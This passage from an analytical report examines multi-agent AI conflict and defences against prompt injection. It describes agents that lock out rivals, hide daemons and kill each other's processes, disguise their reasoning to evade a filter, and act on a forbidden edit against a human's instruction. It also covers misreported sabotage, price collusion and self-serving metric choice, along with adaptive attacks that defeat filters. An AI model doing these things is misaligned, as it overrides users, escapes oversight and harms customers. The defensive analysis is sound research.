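The 98% figure describes only how the episodes ended. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked out the other agents before resolving the conflict. An episode counts as a truce even if one agent shuts out both rivals before letting them back in and agreeing to stop. Hyrax concludes that more capable models didn't fight less but fought faster and recovered more cleanly. That may be right, but it is hard to tell because Anthropic doesn't say how many episodes included a temporary lockout. Even a short lockout could interrupt a service that people depend on, and a later apology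 wouldn't restore any lost work.

In the best outcomes, the agents recognised that their orders conflicted and that the other agents weren't hostile. They removed their malicious code, left notes explaining what had happened and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that the other agents had acted with integrity and admitted, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a background program it had hidden.

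Anthropic suspects that the models differ in how consistently they consider other agents' goals and likely reactions. It attributes the endless escalation of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to repeatedly failing to do this. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it against alternatives.

Newer models may instead behave well because they are better at recognising tests and suspect they are in one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, which covers the model's abilities and safety, found that the model was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. Artificially reducing this awareness didn't change the model's behaviour dramatically, which is evidence against this explanation. But the card's tests differed from the turf war, so they don't rule it out.

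### Whether a truce serves the users

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament. They agreed to compare the backend's performance in each language and keep the winner. The Rust agent looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents gave up their tasks.

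*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* objects that this kind of truce fails two of the three users, because the agents agree among themselves to drop those users' requirements. The number of disappointed users isn't a strong objection by itself, since the orders were incompatible and two users would have been disappointed however the conflict ended.

The better objection is that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users. A company might want Go because its programmers know it, or TypeScript because the rest of its software uses it, but a performance test doesn't account for either reason. Nobody had authorised the agents to decide by speed, and the Rust agent stood to gain from the choice of test.

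A truce that ends with a request for human help avoids this problem because the users can still choose. The 98% figure means that Mythos 5 agents almost always stopped fighting, but it doesn't show how often they handed the decision back, because Anthropic's definition of a truce covers both kinds of ending. The best response would have been to leave the Python version running, tell the users that their orders conflicted, and perhaps offer the new versions for comparison.

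Outside experiments, agents can also mistake each other's consent for a user's permission. The *System Card* describes a case from Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5 in which one agent had started another to help with its work. The helper cited an instruction from the first agent as approval to edit a running job, although both agents had noted that a human had told them not to edit it.

Users who rely on the agents' own reports may not find out what happened. Hyrax cites an April 2026 study in which the UK AI Security Institute examined runs where Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage. In 65% of those runs, the model's report differed from its reasoning. (Hyrax later attributes this figure to Anthropic, whose turf-war study didn't measure it.) The rate may not apply to agents that have just made peace, some of which confessed in detail, but it is a good reason to check the files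 and logs as well as the agents' account.

### A real fight over shared files

Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in "real-world deployment" inspired the experiment, but it doesn't identify the case. The most likely candidate appears in the *System Card*, published two months earlier, which also uses the phrase "turf wars".

Anthropic had given Mythos 5 agents mathematics problems. A fault in the surrounding software sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a request limit. Many of the agents killed others that were using the same resources and tried to avoid being killed. They disguised their programs, started decoys and ran background scripts to remove duplicates.

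Some of the agents also tried to disguise the language of their reasoning because they had wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading it and shutting down their programs when it found certain words. The shutdowns resulted from other agents' actions, but these agents didn't blame a rival.

This case suggests that agents can fight without contradictory orders. Nothing in the description indicates that one agent's solution would have ruled out another's, and the agents seem to have fought only because they shared limited resources. They also ran on Mythos 5, which made peace in nearly every episode of the later experiment, yet the card doesn't mention a truce. Anthropic's internal users had worked with several versions of Mythos 5 before its release, so these agents may have behaved somewhat differently from the version in the experiment.

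If this is the case Anthropic meant by "real-world deployment", it happened inside the company, though the phrase could easily suggest a customer's system. The monitoring that the card drew on covered most of Anthropic's internal use of the model, including both tests and ordinary work.

The card calls turf wars very rare. They were less common than other misbehaviour, such as getting around restrictions, which itself appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. The low rate is reassuring about Mythos 5 in general, but it is little evidence of how often agents fight when they share a workspace. Suppose one response in 100,000 comes from a fight, and only one in 1,000 comes from agents that share a folder by accident. Then 1% of those agents' responses come from fights. The card doesn't provide the second number, so nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the real rate.

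Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 and its later card for Mythos 5.1 both summarize internal monitoring, and neither summary mentions turf wars. The problem may have become rarer, but a short summary could also leave out something that happened only once.

### How unusual the conditions were

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* treats the experiment as a stress test. The researchers gave the agents both contradictory orders and root access, a combination the essay considers rare in normal use. The experiment can therefore show how a conflict develops once it starts, but not how often conflicts start. This is a fair reading of the 98%, 60% and 61% figures. Each model's 120 episodes repeated a single scenario, so even a precise result may not apply to other scenarios.

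But the conditions may be more common than the essay suggests. Two departments could easily give agents incompatible instructions for the same system, since people in large companies already give each other conflicting instructions. Broad permissions are also fairly common, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had them. In that study, an agent tried to shut down others after an outsider misled it, but the agents in the turf war fought without an outsider misleading them.

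Anthropic also found agents harming each other without hostility. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. Each tried to get ahead by requesting a place as often as 30 times a second. In one run, almost all of them lost out, as the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one for every 20,500.

Agents with compatible goals mostly didn't sabotage each other. When Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a computer game together over 12 hours, the older models often made changes that clashed. Groups of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but completed few of them. Anthropic reports abandoned work in this experiment but does not report lockouts or malware. The same two models fought to the end in the turf war. The agents building the game shared a goal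 and had a forum where they could talk, and each difference may have helped prevent sabotage. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely touching each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed a high proportion of their changes.

In every turf-war episode, all three agents were copies of the same model. Copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. This similarity could make a fight worse, because all three agents would escalate in the same way at the same time. It could also make peace easier, because when one agent seeks a truce, the other two are probably seeking one too.

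A group that mixes models might do much worse than a group of only Mythos 5 agents did. A truce requires every agent to agree, so a single copy of Sonnet 4.6 could keep two copies of Mythos 5 from reaching one. The two Mythos agents might then lock it out, and they would be well able to. The experiment doesn't cover mixed groups, though companies that use agents from several developers would have them.

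All the models also came from Anthropic, which designed the experiment and classified the outcomes. The results are unflattering to the company, which makes them more credible. But Anthropic published them in a blog post without a full paper or the code, so an outside team would have to rebuild the test from a short description, and none appears to have published a replication. The fight over shared files is the best supporting evidence, but it also came from Anthropic and involved copies of one model.

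### One lying source among four

In the turf war, agents were too quick to see malice. Anthropic also tested the opposite mistake, trusting a source that lies.

In this test, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it can't observe. It relies on reports from four scouts, which are scripts rather than AI models. Each scout reports part of the truth, and the parts overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the agent that a scout may be unreliable, but it can work this out because the false reports eventually contradict the honest ones.

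Suppose traffic moves at 30 km/h on the first route and 40 km/h on the second. Two honest scouts report 30 for the first route, and the liar reports 90. The average of the three reports is 50, so an agent that trusts everyone takes the first route, which is slower. An agent that ignores the liar averages 30 and takes the second route.

Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules like these. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, whatever the contradictions. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two others expose it. If $A$ is the accuracy of the agent's decisions, the value of its scepticism is

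$$\frac{A_{\text{model}} - A_{\text{trust everyone}}}{A_{\text{learn who lies}} - A_{\text{trust everyone}}}.$$

An agent scores 0 if it did no better than it would have by believing everything, and 1 if it did as well as the rule that catches the liar. For example, if believing everything gave the right answer 60% of the time and the rule gave it 90% of the time, an agent that was right 84% of the time would score 0.8.

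Newer models closed more of this gap. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The models ranked in the same order in every scenario Anthropic tried.

This result is encouraging, but the deception was fairly easy to detect because there was only one liar and the honest scouts reported enough of the same facts to expose it. The code reviewer that read the false note about older phones had no second source, so it could not have caught the falsehood by comparing sources. Two liars that agreed would also be much harder to catch, because the agent might conclude that an honest scout was the liar.

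#### When the lone source is right

An agent that learns to distrust any agent that differs from the rest may ignore one that has important information. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four had favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also had facts that the others lacked, and together these favoured the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

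In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right in nearly every case, so the models could weigh the evidence. The groups went wrong because they failed to combine it, either because agents didn't share their own facts or because the group gave those facts too little weight.

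Making agents more suspicious would therefore help against liars but could hurt groups whose members need to believe each other. Anthropic argues that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that better judgement can reduce both gullibility and excessive suspicion. In the turf war, however, Mythos-class models often locked out their rivals before making peace, so good judgement about evidence doesn't guarantee restraint.

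Training agents to resist manipulation can have side effects too. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic added such training, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. It isn't clear how much each contributed.

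### Cooperation without permission

In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents cooperated with each other without authorisation during the break-in at Hugging Face, and some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Preventing conflict between agents would not have stopped them.

Claude agents also cooperated against people's interests in Anthropic's study. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, each with orders to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Real customers would have paid more as a result.

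Anderson argues that developers will have trouble avoiding both conflict and collusion. Agents that defer to a group are less likely to fight but more likely to join in when the group misbehaves. Agents that stick to their own tasks may resist the group but start fights with other agents. The argument is convincing as a warning about training, but reducing one problem doesn't always worsen the other. An agent can avoid both by stopping to ask its user when it meets a conflict or when other agents invite it to break a rule.

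Developers' published tests would reveal little about either problem. In the companies' system cards, Anderson found only one test of how agents behave towards each other, Vending-Bench Arena, apart from some basic tests in the Opus 5 card of what groups of agents can do.

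## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A misled agent can do harm only through the tools and permissions it has. In 2024 most defences against prompt injection tried to keep hostile text from influencing the agent. By 2026 many researchers assumed that some hostile text would always get through and concentrated on limiting what the agent could do next.

AI companies have partly accepted this view. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises against relying on detection alone in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). It recommends combining probabilistic controls, such as a classifier that flags suspicious text, with deterministic ones, such as a block on outgoing network traffic. Deterministic controls work the same way whatever the agent has read.

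### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist injection by giving it tasks whose data contains a planted instruction and teaching it to ignore that instruction and finish the user's task. StruQ (2024) and MetaSecAlign (2025) work this way. Developers can also add a filter, a separate model that checks text entering or leaving the agent. A filter doesn't require changes to the agent's own model, which helps companies that use someone else's.

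Other defences change how the software presents the text. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell where it came from, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the data probably triggered the call, not the user's request.

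Most of these defences let almost nothing through in their developers' tests. But the tests mostly used fixed collections of known attacks.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. For each defence, they chose whichever of four attack methods looked most promising. Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find effective changes in wording, reinforcement learning trains a second model to write attacks, and evolutionary search keeps rewriting the best attempts so far. The fourth method was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

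All four methods work by trial and error. The attacker tries some texts, sees how well each one did, and uses the best to write the next batch. These are the results for nine of the defences:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
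| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| MELON | Second run with another request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

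Many of the texts that got past the filters didn't look harmful and contained no clear attempt to override the user. A filter strict enough to catch them would also block many legitimate messages, and combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

These rates describe a determined attacker with plenty of computing power. In the filter tests, the attacker could also see the filter's confidence score after each try. Somebody who plants text on a web page and hopes an agent reads it gets no such feedback. The study is strong evidence that these defences won't stop a serious attacker, but it doesn't mean that 90% of real injections succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the malicious injections Google found on the public web were crude.

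### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 that Hamsen and colleagues cite from Anthropic, 21.7% over 100 attempts, then gives

$$p = 1-(1-0.217)^{1/100} \approx 0.0024,$$

or about 0.24% per attempt. At that rate, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 91% of the time. An attacker could also make a single attempt on each of 10,000 projects and expect about 24 successes. Weaker models are much easier targets. Hamsen and colleagues give 40.7% over 100 attempts for Sonnet 4.5, and 58.4% over just ten for Haiku 4.5.

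Real attempts aren't independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results in a test by the security company Gray Swan:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap probably exists because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance against half of all targets and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate is 5%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only about half the time. The 0.24% for Opus 4.6 therefore probably understates the success rate of a first attempt. For Opus 4.5, the same calculation turns 63% into about 1% per attempt, but the measured rate was nearly five times as high.

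Adaptive attackers also break the assumption. They learn about the defence from each failure, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. Once they find wording that works, they may succeed nearly every time. No formula can predict this, so testers have to let an adaptive attacker make all the attempts.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 against prompt injections from Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its attempts. In coding tasks, Shade failed at every goal even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through the screen, as a person would, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. With 200 attempts, Shade achieved 78.6% of its goals, or 57.1% when Anthropic added extra safeguards. Anthropic expects lower rates in ordinary use, because the scenarios were simple and the model could always find the injection.

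These percentages seem to come from few cases. The 200-attempt rates are all multiples of 1/14 for computer use and 1/40 for coding, which suggests that the tests had about 14 and 40 goals, respectively. With 40 goals, a result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

### Results for newer models

Later models have done better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. A failure rate of nearly 3% is high for an agent that strangers can target as often as they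 like.

A low attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, quotes a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Anthropic's Fable 5 in coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If this is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the model is very hard to mislead. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

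Companies' injection results are also hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four kinds of use of Opus 4.8. OpenAI published one score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. Even one company's results may not be comparable over time. VentureBeat reports a 31% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards were applied, while Opus 4.6 had failed in only 2% to 3% of scenarios in an earlier browser test. The later test was probably much harder.

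Outsiders still find attacks that work. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to emphasise such results, but wunderwuzzi's attack on Claude Code also succeeded against a model that had passed a vendor's fixed test.

### Separating the plan from the data

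Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere designed CaMeL (2025) so that an agent can be safe even if its model fails to recognise an attack. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and sends him a message about a meeting. CaMeL handles this in five steps:

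1. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the chat can't make it send or delete anything.
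4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. The policy might forbid messages to an address from an untrusted source.

The division between the two models protects the sequence of actions. Planted text may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

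An attacker could still post a false address for Bob, and the correct program would then send the message to the wrong person. The labels and policies are there to prevent this. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, labels run in order from trusted data, through user-supplied and untrusted data, to the output of the quarantined model. If the program calculates $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

$$\text{label}(z) = \max\big(\text{label}(x), \text{label}(y)\big),$$

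so one untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. But Bob's real address comes from the same chat as the false one and gets the same label. A strict policy therefore blocks the honest message too, unless the software asks the user to confirm the address.

#### What CaMeL costs and misses

In its designers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That drop may be acceptable for routine office work. CaMeL is less suited to tasks where an agent must read something before it can plan its next step, as an agent investigating break-ins often must.

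CaMeL also doesn't protect against false statements. If the code reviewer used CaMeL, its program might read the change and the project notes, ask the quarantined model whether the change is acceptable, and post the answer. The false note about older phones could still lead the model to approve the change. But the label would show that the approval depended on untrusted text, so a policy could at least block an automatic merge.

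*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the interpreter for using a form of Python, whose flexible handling of data types and errors makes it hard to guarantee where information can flow. The paper recommends a language built for security instead. Nasr and colleagues, five of whom had helped design CaMeL, didn't include it among the 12 defences they attacked, so the comparison with filters is incomplete. However, most of their attacks varied the wording, and CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on wording.

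Nikolaou and colleagues address another limitation, which is that CaMeL checks its policies one tool call at a time while the program runs. Suppose a security team requires approval from its incident-response staff before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL may discover this only at the end of a long investigation. CaMeLoT expresses the rule as

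$$\text{Always}\big(\text{isolated}(\text{host}) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(\text{host})\big)$$

and examines every path through the program before the program starts. If one path breaks the rule, the software describes it to the privileged model, which can then repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

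CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. A user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the orchestrator correctly handled the planted text as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its written request to the notification agent, which treats everything in such a request as trusted. The notification agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program. The researchers had set no security policies. A policy that allowed email only to approved addresses might have stopped the message.

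Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. They tested it with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo:

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

The 0.2% probably understates the danger of protecting each agent separately, since an attack designed for the boundary between agents got through. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that, in a separate benchmark, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than CaMeL on each agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this loss tended to shrink with more capable models, which cope better with the restrictions.

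### Permissions, isolation and approval

Companies can also limit an agent without redesigning it. Hamsen and colleagues give an example of least privilege in which Claude sorts pull requests by their titles. Claude may read only the file containing the title and write to only one other file. Ordinary code then checks that the second file contains one of three permitted categories. Only a later step, which Claude doesn't control, uses the GitHub token to apply the label. An injection in the title could do little more than cause a wrong label.

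Least privilege doesn't prevent an agent from misusing a permission it needs, such as Claude's permission to post comments at ambient-code. Long tasks also need different permissions at different stages. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting each permission only when the agent needs it and revoking it afterwards, but acknowledges this is inconvenient for recurring tasks such as updating a calendar every day.

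The forum also discusses the "lethal trifecta", a combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who wants to steal data through an agent generally needs all three. An email assistant normally has them, but a company can largely remove the third by letting it write only to approved addresses. Removing one of the three defends well against theft but does little to prevent sabotage, since an agent with no private data and no outside connection can still delete files. The restriction also has to apply to a whole team of agents, since they can pass tasks to each other.

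Isolation, such as running the agent in a sandbox, could have kept the malicious program in the Friendly Fire experiment away from the user's own files. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that if the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still lead the agent to send confidential data in a plausible message. Isolation also doesn't correct a false report that a misled agent gives to people outside the sandbox.

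Human approval can catch some of these mistakes, especially if the software requests it only before serious or irreversible actions. But the forum notes that users may approve requests without reading them, and that multi-agent systems may have so many agents working in parallel and influencing each other that nobody can review every output. Even someone who reads a request carefully may not know enough to object, as with the false note about older phones.

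### How much better models can help

People who expect models to become resistant can point to rapid progress. When the models ran without extended thinking or extra safeguards, Shade achieved 87.5% of its coding goals against Sonnet 4.5, 17.5% against Opus 4.5 and none against Opus 4.6. Better models can also help where permissions can't, by noticing that a plausible statement conflicts with other evidence. Mythos 5 identified a lying scout, which supports this argument, though it needed evidence from the honest scouts to do so.

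Sceptics reply that a model's resistance is never certain. Schneier wrote in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI has also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Kim and colleagues argue that protecting single components isn't enough, and that more flexible agents are generally less secure. An agent that can read anything, use any tool and plan its own work is more useful than a restricted one, but it also gives attackers more opportunities.

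The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. If attackers make $n$ attempts, a share $p$ of them succeed and each success costs $L$, the expected loss is

$$n \times p \times L.$$

Training and filters reduce $p$, while permissions and isolation mostly reduce $L$. An attacker can offset a tenfold fall in $p$ with ten times as many attempts, which automation makes easy. More attempts don't give the agent new permissions, so limits outside the model are safer where a single success would be disastrous, such as on a company's live systems. They help much less when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. A code reviewer has to be able to approve changes, so whether it approves the faulty one depends on its judgement and on having a reliable record of who changed the project note.

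## Securing the links between agents

A reviewer that relies on another agent's report about the project note needs to check who changed the note, who sent the report, whether anyone altered it on the way and what the sender had read. Several defences deal only with messages between agents.

### Identity, signatures and provenance

An agent with a verified identity can prove who it is, usually with a credential from the company that runs it. This stops an impostor from joining a team under a real agent's name. The proof has to come through a channel that an impostor couldn't control. Doug and Mira's check of their owner's identity didn't meet this requirement, because it relied on the Discord account that was in doubt.

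Signing protects individual messages against forgery and alteration. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a code from the text, and the receiver's software checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes a character or writes a message without the secret key. A signed message can still be false, because the agent that tests the phone app would sign its report that older phones are out of scope, and the signature would be valid even though the false note had misled the agent.

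Provenance can expose that mistake if the record includes the files each agent read and who last changed them. It would then show that the conclusion depends on a recently edited note, whereas a record of agents alone would end at the tester. Even the fuller record becomes less useful as the work goes on, because an agent that has read 300 files could have taken a claim from any of them.

### Checks on handovers

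Software can check the format and length of each message passed between agents, and use a classifier to look for text that reads like an instruction. These checks can stop planted commands, as well as messages long enough to crowd out the receiver's own instructions. They would let the tester's report through, because it is short and well formed and contains no instruction.

Limits on delegation determine what one agent can get another to do. The strictest rule allows a task only the permissions that everyone in the chain has. If $P_0$ is what the user may do, and $P_1$ to $P_n$ are the permissions of the agents that handle the task in turn, the last agent may use only

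$$P_0 \cap P_1 \cap \dots \cap P_n.$$

This would have stopped the demonstration in which a web agent that couldn't run code got a code agent to run it. But it would also stop most ordinary teamwork, since companies build teams so that one agent can use tools another lacks. A more practical rule attaches permissions to the user's request, though somebody still has to decide what each request needs. A request to summarise a web page would carry permission to read the page but not to run code, whichever agent does the work.

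Existing standards only partly support such limits. OAuth, a common standard for letting one program act for a user, can handle a single handover. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* points out that OAuth doesn't fully settle what happens when agent A delegates to agent B, which then calls on agent C. Responsibility and permissions can fragment across that chain.

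Jha and colleagues proposed in 2025 to restrict the sequences of actions that a group of agents may take. This could help against attacks like the one in the hijacking demonstration. Summarising a page needs only two handovers, from the orchestrator to the web agent and back, so software that enforced this sequence would block the web agent's request to the code agent, however convincing the planted text was. The software couldn't catch a false summary, because the summary travels along the permitted path. Like CaMeL's fixed plans, permitted sequences are also a poor fit for open-ended work such as investigating a break-in.

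Monitoring who contacts whom is a looser control. The monitor compares messages with the team's usual pattern and raises an alert when, say, the web agent contacts the code agent for the first time. It can detect attacks that nobody wrote a rule against, but a change in legitimate work can also trigger a false alarm.

### Fourteen attack routes into one team

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests four such defences on a team of six agents that analyses company filings. An orchestrator directs agents that retrieve documents, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output. The attacker controls something that at least one agent reads, but not the agents themselves.

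Paul and Nandy identified 14 routes for this attacker and tried 50 attack texts on each. They counted an attack as successful if an agent acted outside its permitted role. At first, the agents' only protection was written instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

| Where the attack enters | Success rate of each route | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Overriding instructions 22%, posing as the system 18%, changing the task midway 16% | 19% |
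| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%, replies from outside services 44%, altered data formats 38%, poisoned tool descriptions 42% | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's reply 36%, overlong replies 28%, imitation of system formatting 34%, requests outside the intended chain 26% | 31% |
| Orchestrator's coordination | Misrouted tasks 32%, corrupted combination of results 28%, workflows that don't stop 24% | 28% |

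The overall rate was 31.2%. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest rate among the three for each route. A company that uses just one of these models might therefore see a somewhat lower rate. They also report that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable, but their list of targets names only four agents individually, so readers may learn little from this figure about the other two.

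The first defence signs every message and attaches a record of the agents that contributed to it. The second checks format, length and content whenever a message enters or leaves an agent. The third limits each agent to the tools for its role and enforces that limit outside the model. The fourth is a separate monitoring agent that can read all messages but not change them.

This table gives the success rate of attacks with each defence. The last column averages over the 14 routes.

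| Protection | User's request | Tool outputs | Messages | Orchestrator | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Signing and provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
| Checks at each boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Monitoring | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
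| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Boundary checks helped most overall because they work best on tool outputs, the most dangerous category. Limiting tools by role blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool but reduced overall attack success the least, because many attacks didn't need one.

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the weighting that produces their 31.2% gives 3.2%. The average of the first two columns is 4.2%. If the reported figure is a slip, it slightly understates the improvement.

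The result for signing is harder to accept. Paul and Nandy say the rate fell from 31% to 2.8% because planted instructions can't forge a signature. But a misled agent would sign its own harmful reply, just as the tester would. They also say signing prevents only three of the four message routes, leaving out overlong replies, which succeeded 28% of the time. Even if signing stopped the other three completely, the average would still be $28/4 = 7\%$, not 2.8%. The provenance record may have helped, or the testers may have inserted their attack texts as unsigned messages. The boundary checks also had no effect on this category, which is odd because they include a length limit.

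#### What one small test can show

When an attack text failed early on, Paul and Nandy rewrote it to get past an agent's instructions. They did not adapt the texts to the new defences, which they tested with a fixed set of 50 texts per route. Some of the improvement may therefore exist only because the attacks suited the undefended team. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review in which such attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time.

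The defences caused little delay, adding 225 milliseconds to a 15-message workflow that takes 4.8 seconds. False alarms would be a bigger problem. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages, so if its errors are independent, about 29% of harmless workflows of this length would have at least one false alarm. A team that stops at every alarm would need help to finish those workflows.

Monitoring would also be harder at a larger company. Six agents have $6 \times 5 = 30$ possible one-way links, but 200 agents have 39,800, and many of those links might be used rarely and for good reasons. The monitoring agent also has to read hostile messages, which exposes it to the same attacks as other security agents. All three models date from 2024. The study gives good reason to combine several kinds of defence, but its percentages probably don't carry over to other systems.

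### A detector that changes with the attacks

A monitor's model of normal work goes out of date when a company adds agents or tools, and attackers change their methods too. *OpenEvoShield* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that keeps learning about normal work and attackers' methods as they change.

In each round of conversation, OpenEvoShield draws a graph with agents as points and messages as links. It scores individual agents, small groups and the whole graph for unusual behaviour. Its model of normal behaviour changes slowly, so that one strange round doesn't redefine what is normal. Its three attack detectors learn about ten times as fast. If a pattern doesn't fit any known category, OpenEvoShield labels it unknown. It can then exclude suspicious agents from later rounds.

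The test lasted 100 rounds, and all agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. The attacks stayed the same for the first 30 rounds. For the next 40, a new variant appeared every five rounds while the honest agents' behaviour shifted. The last 30 rounds introduced kinds of attack that were new to the detector.

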